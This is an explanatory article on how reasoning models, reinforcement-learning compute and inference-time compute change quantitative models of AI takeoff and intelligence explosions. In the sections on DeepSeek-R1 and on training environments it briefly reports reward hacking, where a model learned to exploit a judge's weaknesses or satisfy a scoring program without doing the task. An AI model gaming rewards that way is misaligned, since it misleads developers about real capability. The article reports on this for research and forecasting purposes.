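# How reasoning models and reinforcement-learning scaling changed AI takeoff models

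## Takeoff models before reasoning models, and what reasoning models do differently

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability grows as AI increasingly automates AI research. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces equations for this process back to computer scientists of the 1980s and 1990s. More recent models draw on growth economics instead, and tie their equations to measurable quantities such as chips, dollars and the arithmetic operations used in training.

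"Takeoff" is the period between AI that matters a great deal and AI that can do nearly everything, and its start and end points are partly a matter of choice. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the start at human-level AI. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, which set out the Full Takeoff Model, put it earlier. The report defined takeoff as the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from the change and could finish it within a year. Davidson conceded that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but 5% might reflect a single success such as driving, and by 50% the world might already look very different.

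The length of a takeoff matters because governments, companies and safety researchers would have only that long to respond. A model also puts its assumptions in writing, so a critic can change one and see what happens. For *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code for Davidson's model and built a public website with adjustable inputs. The outputs still depend on guesses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says of its own later model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model.

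### The chain from chips to automated research

The Full Takeoff Model grew out of the "Bio Anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how fast better algorithms would lower that amount and how fast training runs would grow, assuming that algorithms and hardware improved at steady exponential rates. The plain-language post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes two major changes Davidson made. In his model, research spending drives progress in algorithms and chips, with diminishing returns, and AI systems take over part of the research well before they reach human level. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, kept most of this framework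 and added a model of the whole economy, in which an imaginary planner divides output among consumption, chips, research and other capital.

Both models begin with spending and chips, which determine training compute: the number of operations in the largest training run. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute:

E = S × C

C is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and S is software efficiency relative to a base year. If S is 1 in 2020 and 10 in some later year, one operation in the later year achieves as much as ten did in 2020. All algorithmic progress counts as an increase in S, so a better training method and a bigger data centre have the same effect on E.

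If a developer's largest training run grows fourfold in a year while its algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient, its effective compute rises by a factor of 4 × 2.5 = 10, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Both rates are realistic. Training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold a year, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). For algorithms, GATE draws on studies in which the raw compute needed for a given benchmark result halves every 9 to 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7x to 2.5x a year. At 1.7x, the developer's effective compute would grow by a factor of about 7 rather than 10.

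Effective compute then determines the share of tasks that AI can perform. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson's best guess was that AI could perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10^32 FLOP and 100% at 10^36, both in terms of 2020 software. This difference of four orders of magnitude (OOMs) is the "effective FLOP gap", and the evidence for its size is weak. Comparisons of brain size suggested about two OOMs, while the visible improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, whose training run was some 300 times bigger, suggested about five. Davidson thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In GATE, the automated share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute between the model's endpoints. Under that rule, with Davidson's numbers, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the share would rise from 20% to 100% in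 four years.

That is still only a projection. The feedback comes from the last link, where automated labour raises software efficiency. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in software research. People move to the other half, doubling the human labour on each task, and AI does its half at least as fast, so research output doubles. With abundant AI labour the gain is larger, though the tasks that only people can do limit it. Davidson put the speed-up from automating a share x of the tasks between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3, or between 2 and 8 when x is one half. Faster research raises S, a higher S raises E, and a higher E automates more tasks. Diminishing returns weaken this feedback. From admittedly shaky spending data, Davidson estimated that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

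In the best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if humans do all the work and about 5 if AI does part of it. Across ten thousand simulations with varied inputs, the median takeoff was about three years. Of the runs that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth had a takeoff of less than ten months. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. The AI Futures Project reports that newer data moves the model's median date for human-level AI from about 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

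The last link is less direct in GATE. Software efficiency grows with spending on software research, and the equations contain no separate count of AI researchers. Automation raises the economy's output, and the planner reinvests part of it. Epoch chose this design for simplicity, but it makes GATE poorly suited to asking whether AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating their own progress.

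### Fixed capability at a stable running cost

C counts only the operations used in training. This assumes that a model's capability stops changing when training ends, and that running the model takes a stable amount of compute per unit of work. Training is then a fixed cost, because a developer pays once for the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and can copy them freely. Use is a running cost, and GATE calculates the number of "digital workers" on a task by dividing the compute available for it by the compute one worker needs.

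This made AI labour easy to count. Davidson guessed that human-level AI would need 10^16 FLOP per second to run, and calculated that by the time anyone could train such a system, there would be enough chips to run about ten trillion copies. At the time of Davidson's report, tens of thousands of people worked on software for leading AI systems. On those numbers, automation has to wait for AI to be trained, but hardly ever for the compute to run it.

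Later work kept the convention. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an AI researcher a single running cost, c. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explicitly assumes that developers use additional inference compute to run more instances and do not increase the compute per instance. It mentions that models had recently begun to use more compute to reason, but its estimate of research effort follows the number of AI researchers.

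The standard argument for explosive growth, which Ord sets out, depends heavily on a stable running cost. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI and L for research labour. The rate of progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where λ (at most 1) allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With a constant workforce, growth is slower than exponential. If AI does the research, however, L equals the available compute multiplied by A, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many workers. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential whenever λ exceeds β. Ord describes this as an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since no individual worker has to get smarter.

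Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to measuring research labour on a single scale. Such a scale implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and separates the share of research tasks that AI can perform from how much work it does per unit of compute. The older takeoff models could combine the two because they used one number, effective compute, to determine both.

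Davidson and Epoch both allowed exceptions to the assumption. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times bigger. Davidson estimated that using more runtime compute in this way might cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three OOMs, and including this trade-off moved the best-guess date about five years earlier. In GATE, Epoch's model, extra runtime compute multiplies training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is the factor by which runtime compute grows and m is between 1 and 2. If m is 2, a hundredfold increase in runtime compute makes a training run of 10^30 FLOP count as 10^31. Epoch capped this effect at a few OOMs. In both models, training compute set the main figure and runtime compute adjusted it only within limits. Davidson ranked the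 trade-off last among the seven parameters that mattered most for takeoff speed.

### How developers train and use reasoning models

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its weights to better predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for its reasoning models, on 14.8 trillion tokens. In post-training, developers then use human-written examples and human ratings to turn the text predictor into a usable assistant. Until 2024, most discussion of scaling was about pretraining.

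Researchers already knew that a model often does better if it writes out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. But as Epoch AI explains in an essay on reasoning models, the original GPT-4 gained little from being asked to think for longer, and better prompts brought sharply diminishing returns as the chains grew. Its training to continue text hadn't taught it to make good use of ten thousand tokens of reasoning.

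OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that the model's accuracy rose smoothly both with more reinforcement learning during training and with more time spent on each problem afterwards. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

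OpenAI described its training only in outline. DeepSeek published a detailed account in January 2025, when it released R1 with the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The paper's clearest experiment is R1-Zero, a preliminary model that DeepSeek trained from the pretrained base by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning. The model writes 16 answers to each question. A program compares each answer's final result with the known solution, or runs its code against a set of tests, and rewards the answers that pass. Answers also earn a reward for following a set format, but the intermediate steps are not graded. The training algorithm takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for the group of 16 and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the weights so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

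R1-Zero's score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over this training, and to 86.7% with a vote among several attempts. Its answers grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, though DeepSeek had rewarded only correct results in the right format. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore added example conversations and further rounds of training for R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME, close to R1-Zero's 77.9%.

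The method depends on a reliable and quick way to check answers, which mathematics and programming contests have. For writing, DeepSeek had to use a second model as judge, and found that long training against such a judge taught the model to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In software engineering, testing each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning, and R1 was not much better at it than its predecessor. OpenAI's results also varied by task. Human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks.

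### Where the older chain breaks

A modeller can keep E = S × C and count reasoning as one more algorithmic improvement that raises S, as long as developers keep the same mix of training and every task gets the same amount of computation when the model runs. Reasoning models let developers vary both. An Epoch AI essay gave some support to counting reasoning this way. It called reasoning models continuous with earlier innovations, which had not much changed how developers divide compute between building models and serving users, though it acknowledged that data on this were very limited.

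Training compute now has two parts: pretraining compute, used to predict existing text, and reinforcement learning (RL) compute, much of which generates the model's own attempts at answering questions. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those of pretraining. One such limit is the supply of hard questions with checkable answers, which has no equivalent in pretraining. Two developers who each use 10^27 FLOP but divide it differently can produce models that are good at different things, yet a single C puts both models at the same point on the line from 20% to 100% of tasks.

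Capability also depends on how much compute the model uses on each task. o1 solved between 74% and 93% of the AIME problems, depending on how many attempts it made and how the final answer was chosen. A version that OpenAI trained further for programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. It scored 362 points, above the gold-medal threshold, when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. The tasks such a model can automate therefore depend on the budget per task as well as the training run. The mapping in the Full Takeoff Model takes only effective training compute as its input, with Davidson's trade-off as an adjustment.

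Older takeoff models calculate the number of AI workers by dividing the available compute by the amount each worker uses, but with reasoning models that amount varies with the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1 uses few tokens on simple questions and many on hard ones, and that R1-Zero used more tokens per answer as its accuracy rose during training. The chips that let o1 attempt a thousand problems once each could instead let it attempt one problem a thousand times. A developer with a fixed stock of chips therefore has to choose between running more AI researchers and making each one perform better.

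## Reinforcement-learning compute as a separate training input

A modeller who gives RL compute its own term in a takeoff model has to know how fast developers can increase it and how much each increase improves capability. The first reasoning models used so little RL compute that a tenfold increase hardly changed the total cost of training. RL compute could therefore grow very fast until it became a large part of that cost.

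### RL compute in the first reasoning models

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated it for several models from their developers' disclosures. Epoch put the RL stage of DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million, against 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining its base model. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1, took 140,000 hours on H100 chips. That is roughly 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta had used to pretrain the underlying Llama model. RL for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10^20 FLOP. Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning chains written by other reasoning models, so their low figures are a poor guide to how much compute it takes to advance the frontier. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10^26 FLOP in total.

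OpenAI gave no absolute figure for the RL compute used to train o1 or o3. At o3's launch, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. Epoch inferred that the axis measured only RL compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training would have solved almost none of the problems. The full releases of o1 and o3 were only four months apart.

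Epoch's estimate of R1's RL compute was probably too high. Epoch assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during RL, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers come to only about 50 billion tokens, even at a generous average of 10,000 each. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL stage at 100,000 H800 hours, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed during RL, which would put 100,000 hours at between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP. R1 went through further rounds of RL, but these would have to be about ten times larger than R1-Zero's RL stage to reach Epoch's estimate.

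### The catch-up calculation

If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every four months, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3, it would grow by 0.25 OOMs a month. Epoch put the growth of total training compute at about 4x a year, which is 0.6 OOMs a year or 0.05 a month. The gap between them would shrink by 0.2 OOMs a month, so a gap of g OOMs would close in

t = g / (0.25 − 0.05) = 5g months

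A gap of two OOMs closes in 10 months and a gap of three in 15, so RL compute would catch up between March and August 2026, counting from May 2025. If frontier developers had started from the lower figure for R1-Zero, the gap would have been about 3.5 OOMs and RL compute would catch up in late 2026. The result also depends on the growth rate. Epoch considered a tenfold rise every three to five months plausible, and over that range a three-OOM gap takes 11 to 20 months to close. Epoch wrote that RL might reach the frontier of total training compute "perhaps within a year".

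RL compute is part of total training compute, so once it has caught up with the total, it can grow no faster than the total does. Scaling RL starts to require large increases in total compute well before that point. Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining. Ten times more RL raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times pretraining compute, an increase of 9%. If RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times pretraining compute, a factor of 5.5. A developer whose total training compute grows 4x a year needs about 15 months to increase it by that much.

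Growth of 4x a year may not last either. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a set of databases updated in November 2026, shows Anthropic's compute spending still rising at that rate. But the top companies have been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share of that supply within a few years. Their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world produces, and growth in RL compute would slow along with growth in their other compute.

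### RL's share of training since mid-2025

In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs with RL "at pretraining scale", meaning with about as much compute as pretraining. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, which xAI had released five months earlier. xAI also credited new infrastructure and algorithms with a sixfold gain in training efficiency. If that gain came on top of the tenfold increase, Grok 4's RL stage had 60 times the effective compute of Grok 3's, and RL has its own software efficiency, which can improve quickly.

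Parity between RL and pretraining can mean equal chip time or equal operations, and xAI did not specify which. During RL, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses less of their capacity than pretraining does. Epoch assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that splits chip time equally between the two performs half as many operations in RL as in pretraining.

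Other developers moved in the same direction at different speeds. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with 3.75% for R1-Zero's RL. It also attributes the weakness of open models on hard tasks to underinvestment in post-training. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a fully open model, pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours, and post-training took about nine days. The developers ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, because theory gives less guidance for post-training than for pretraining. A figure for the final RL run alone would leave out such experiments.

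*Composer* 2.5, a coding model from the coding tool Cursor (since renamed Grok Build), is at the other extreme. It started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says 85% of the model's total compute went into Cursor's own additional training and RL. That share probably includes more than RL, since Cursor trained the previous version with continued pretraining on code and then RL.

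In January 2026, chip and AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel wrote that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling RL compute. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published the share of training compute they spend on RL. In October 2025, Ord judged that they had not quite reached parity between RL and pre-training compute but were probably close.

Epoch predicted that RL would soon stop being a small share of training compute. This has held at xAI and Cursor, and DeepSeek was moving that way. Epoch also predicted that RL growth would then slow, which is harder to check because it requires RL compute figures for several successive frontier models. The only increases on record, from o1 to o3 and from Grok 3 to Grok 4, both date from the period when RL compute was still small enough to grow quickly.

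### The shape of the returns

In May 2025 Epoch knew of no rigorous research on how performance scales with RL compute. Khatri and colleagues published the first large study that October, after experiments at Meta that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of them, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a set of about 53,000 maths problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and measured every 100 training steps how often the model solved those. An S-shaped curve fitted the results well:

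R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling R would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. For the best recipe, B was about 2. At that value, RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems achieves 1% of its eventual gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so almost all of the benefit comes within two OOMs of compute.

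Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first part of a run and comparing its forecast with the rest. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the second half. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02. If each chip sustained about 2.5 × 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of its peak speed, the longest run used around 10^23 FLOP, three orders of magnitude less than the largest training runs of that year.

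The study also varied one choice at a time to find out which parts of the curve it moved.

| Change | Effect on the ceiling (A) | Effect on speed (B and C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the early recipe | Not the main effect |
| Longest allowed answer raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
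| Larger model | Much higher | Overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute |
| Generating answers and updating the model at the same time | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of normalising rewards | About the same | About the same |

Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower performance ceilings and fell behind in long ones. Each method's effect also depended on the others used with it. Once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices, undoing any one of them barely changed the ceiling and mostly slowed training.

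A takeoff model cannot treat A as a fixed limit on what RL can do, because a bigger model or a better recipe has a different A. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, developers use pretraining laws to choose the size and data of a large run in advance, whereas they use RL curves to decide which algorithm to run longer on a model they already have.

Most RL runs stop before they get near a ceiling, and over that range a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two fits in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, once on maths alone and once on maths and code, and both fits explained more than 99% of the variation on average. They then trained for another 150 steps, which nearly doubled the compute. The maths-only model stayed close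 to the straight line, but the model trained on both levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both curves as approximations to a single process, in which RL makes a model choose successful strategies more often. Both are accurate only over a limited range, so a good fit over one range of compute is weak evidence about the next order of magnitude, and takeoff models extrapolate over several. Microsoft AI (2026) designed MAI-Thinking-1's RL system for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. This suggests that developers may be able to stay on the log-linear part of the curve for a long time, though it is one company's account of one model.

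Performance on tasks outside the training set is harder to forecast. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the extrapolations held up on mathematics but were much less reliable on coding and planning. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary RL environments. Pretraining data stay fixed, whereas in RL a model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves, so there is less reason to expect one law to cover every task.

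### How pretraining affects the returns

These curves all start from a given pretrained model. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied pretraining and RL together. Doing this with frontier language models would cost far too much, so they used chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on the moves of human games and then trained them on examples of reasoning, which consisted of possible continuations of a game. Finally they ran RL on puzzles, with a reward only if the model found every correct move. The results followed a joint law:

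R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log C_RL − log C_ref)

L is the model's error in predicting the next token after pretraining, N is its number of parameters, T is the number of tokens it saw in pretraining, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. Because of the first term, a better pretrained model scores higher after the same amount of RL. The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute (logarithms are base 10). This gain rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T, so models pretrained on more tokens also improved more with each increase in RL compute.

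With a small compute budget, putting nearly all of it into pretraining worked best. As the budget grew, further pretraining helped less and the best share for RL increased. From the fitted law, Shen and colleagues calculated that this share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Their budgets were at least five orders of magnitude below the frontier, so the percentages themselves may not apply to frontier models.

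There is more evidence that the two kinds of compute interact. Shen and colleagues repeated the test with a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematics, and again longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster gains from RL. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes the same tendency in Cursor's coding model, where lower pretraining error improved performance after RL. A takeoff model that simply adds the gains from pretraining and RL would miss this interaction, so it would underestimate a developer that scales both and overestimate one that tries to make up for weak pretraining with a lot of RL.

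### Ord's exchange rate

Ord's October 2025 estimate was much more pessimistic. He compared the returns on RL compute and inference-time compute using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plotted accuracy on the AIME against each kind of compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but both axes were logarithmic and covered about two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

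The RL line is about half as steep, so RL needs twice as many OOMs for the same improvement:

increase in RL compute = (increase in inference-time compute)²

In Ord's analysis, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as a threefold increase in inference-time compute, and a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute improves it as much as a 100-fold increase in inference-time compute. Ord found the same pattern in later charts. In the chart from o3's launch, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold. When Ord compared o1 and o3 at different amounts of reasoning, o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had ten times its RL compute. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 was also about threefold on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI had not said how much RL it used for GPT-5.

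Ord added a second conversion to compare RL with pretraining. Older estimates suggested that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference-time compute. Squaring 1,000 gives the equivalent increase in RL compute, which is a factor of one million. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute, so by this estimate RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to deliver one more step of that size. Ord estimated that RL compute had already grown by about that much, and that this had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a similar factor, which is not feasible.

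The threefold rule has a better basis than the millionfold one, though it depends on one company's models and largely on one maths competition. The millionfold figure comes from squaring an uncertain conversion. If 100 times more training were worth 300 times more inference instead of 1,000, it would fall to 90,000. The slope also varies a great deal. If Khatri and colleagues' curve ran from a floor of zero to a ceiling of 100%, it would need a B of only about 0.33 to pass through 26% and 88% four orders of magnitude apart. Their best recipe had a B of about 2. The models, problems and measurements differ, and OpenAI's chart joins two models, but a sixfold difference makes it hard to treat the slope in OpenAI's charts as a general property of RL.

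### Why the slope might be shallow

Ord linked the poor returns to how little information RL provides. In pretraining, a model can learn something from every token, because the text contains the correct continuation. In RL, it may generate 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit of information, which is whether the final answer was correct. Ord estimated that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of training compute as pretraining does.

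Critics soon pointed out that a constant handicap cannot make the slope shallower. Suppose a score rises as a + b log C, and RL wastes all but a fraction 1/k of its compute. The score becomes

a + b log(C/k) = (a − b log k) + b log C

The whole line is lower by b log k, so RL would need far more compute to get started, but each tenfold increase in compute would still add as much as before. For the slope to fall, RL has to become less efficient as training goes on. Ord agreed that his explanation did not have quite the right form.

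Longer answers could make scores rise more slowly with compute. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 training steps, and each still earned a single reward. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the same proportional increase in compute raises it half as much as it would with answers of constant length.

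That accounts for a factor of two. Ord's figures imply a factor of three, because RL needs six OOMs to match two OOMs of pretraining. The rest may come from the uncertain conversion between training and inference, or from other causes. For example, a model that already succeeds nearly every time learns little from one more success. One critic guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many OOMs as pretraining. Matching 100 times more pretraining compute would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, which is still a large increase but far less than the millionfold increase Ord's figures imply.

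The same critic suspected that a shortage of good tasks had made the early curves look worse. While RL was cheap, it was easier to multiply compute than to collect more problems. A model that trains repeatedly on the same problems learns less each time and starts to overfit to them. Once RL is a large part of the budget, it makes sense to spend more on tasks too, and returns should move closer to those of pretraining. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues give this some support. Their runs went through the same problems many times, and the ceiling rose when the researchers permanently dropped any problem that the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

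Using an exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute also assumes that both produce the same skills. A pretraining corpus contains little about how to operate a particular program over hundreds of steps, so a developer may have to teach such skills by letting a model practise. The developer could then reasonably use most of its compute for RL, even if RL were an inefficient way to improve skills that a model can also learn from text.

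Researchers still disagree about how much RL adds that the pretrained model could not already do. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen on a planning task called BoxNet before and after RL on maths problems. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On the 2024 AIME that share fell, although single-attempt accuracy improved. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that RL on easy puzzles mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, RL raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong ones. RL can therefore extend what a model can do as well as make it more reliable, but the balance depends on the task and the starting model.

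For takeoff models, Ord's argument about costs is much more robust than his low estimate of the gains from further increases in RL compute. However much RL compute improves performance, developers could multiply it cheaply only while it was a small part of the total. Ord also attributes most of RL's benefit to the longer chains of reasoning that it makes useful, which developers pay for each time they use the model.

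### The supply of tasks and training environments

A developer can buy more chips and still have too few tasks to train on. RL needs hard problems with checkable answers, and for work that takes many steps it also needs environments, which are simulated websites, programs or workplaces where a model can act and receive a score. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building companies. Maths and coding environments came first, followed by those for office work such as filing reports and editing spreadsheets. The interviewees' main worries included reward hacking, where a model satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, and maintaining quality while hiring many more people to build tasks.

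Spending on reinforcement-learning environments has become comparable to the cost of compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments over the following year. Epoch estimates that training with 10^26 FLOP cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2025 prices.

The number of environments a developer needs depends on how well skills learned in one transfer to others. Big Technology describes how a simulated banking website has to allow for almost every step a user might take, and reports that models trained this way tend to perform poorly in unfamiliar situations. Cheng and colleagues found that transfer was hard to predict. RL on the same maths problems reliably improved maths in both models they tested, but on many other tasks it made one model better and the other worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to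 Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance in every other area. If this is typical, a developer that wants automated AI researchers has to build tasks that resemble AI research, and extra RL compute on competition maths will not substitute for those tasks.

AI can do part of the work of building training tasks. DeepSeek used an automated process to generate more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for DeepSeek-V3.2. Cursor uses earlier versions of Composer to set up and test the software environments in which it trains later ones. It also uses reactions from real users as rewards and releases improved versions several times a day. In the older takeoff models, AI labour speeds up progress by improving algorithms. It can also do so by building training tasks, which becomes more valuable as RL takes a larger share of compute. But research projects that take months to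 prove right or wrong are hard to turn into training tasks, however many AI workers are available.

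## Inference-time compute and what it can substitute for

A developer that runs short of training compute or training tasks can still get better results from a finished model by using more compute on each problem. The important quantity for a takeoff model is how much training this extra compute can replace. Early measurements suggested that the two trade off at a fairly steady rate. Later ones show that the rate depends on how hard the task is for the model, and that on the hardest tasks extra inference-time compute replaces almost no training.

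### Ways to spend more compute on a task

A model can write a longer chain of reasoning, in which each step builds on the ones before. Reasoning models learn to do this during RL, but before them, researchers had to train the skill separately. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise its own answers to competition maths problems. Its accuracy kept rising beyond the four revisions it had practised, but it also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. The researchers therefore picked the final answer from the whole sequence, either by vote or with a verifier, which is a second model trained to judge answers.

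A model can also make many independent attempts at a problem, with one answer selected by a majority vote, a verifier or an automatic test such as running the code. o1's score on the AIME rose from 74% to 93% this way. The result depends on how well the answer is selected. A vote fails if the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, and a verifier may select a wrong answer that looks right.

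Search applies the selector to unfinished answers. In beam search, the model writes N possible first steps, a verifier scores them, and the program keeps the best N/M. The model then writes M continuations of each, bringing the total back to N, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete. Snell and colleagues found that beam search beat choosing the best of N finished answers when N was small, but often did worse when N was large. On easy questions, more search lowered accuracy, probably because it found answers that the verifier mistakenly scored highly.

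Teams of agents combine these methods. A coordinating program splits a job among several copies of a model, then merges or compares their results. Each copy works with software tools for many steps. Takeoff models rely on a distinction between the number of researchers and the inference-time compute each one uses. Teams blur this distinction because ten agents on one project could count as ten researchers, or as one researcher with ten times the compute.

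The best way to divide an inference budget depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested six models on five benchmarks. They raised the token limit per attempt above its usual level and let the models submit answers repeatedly. They also compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long.

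| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain from raising it (points) | Solved in one long attempt | Solved in ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 66% | 72% |
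| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67% | 70% |
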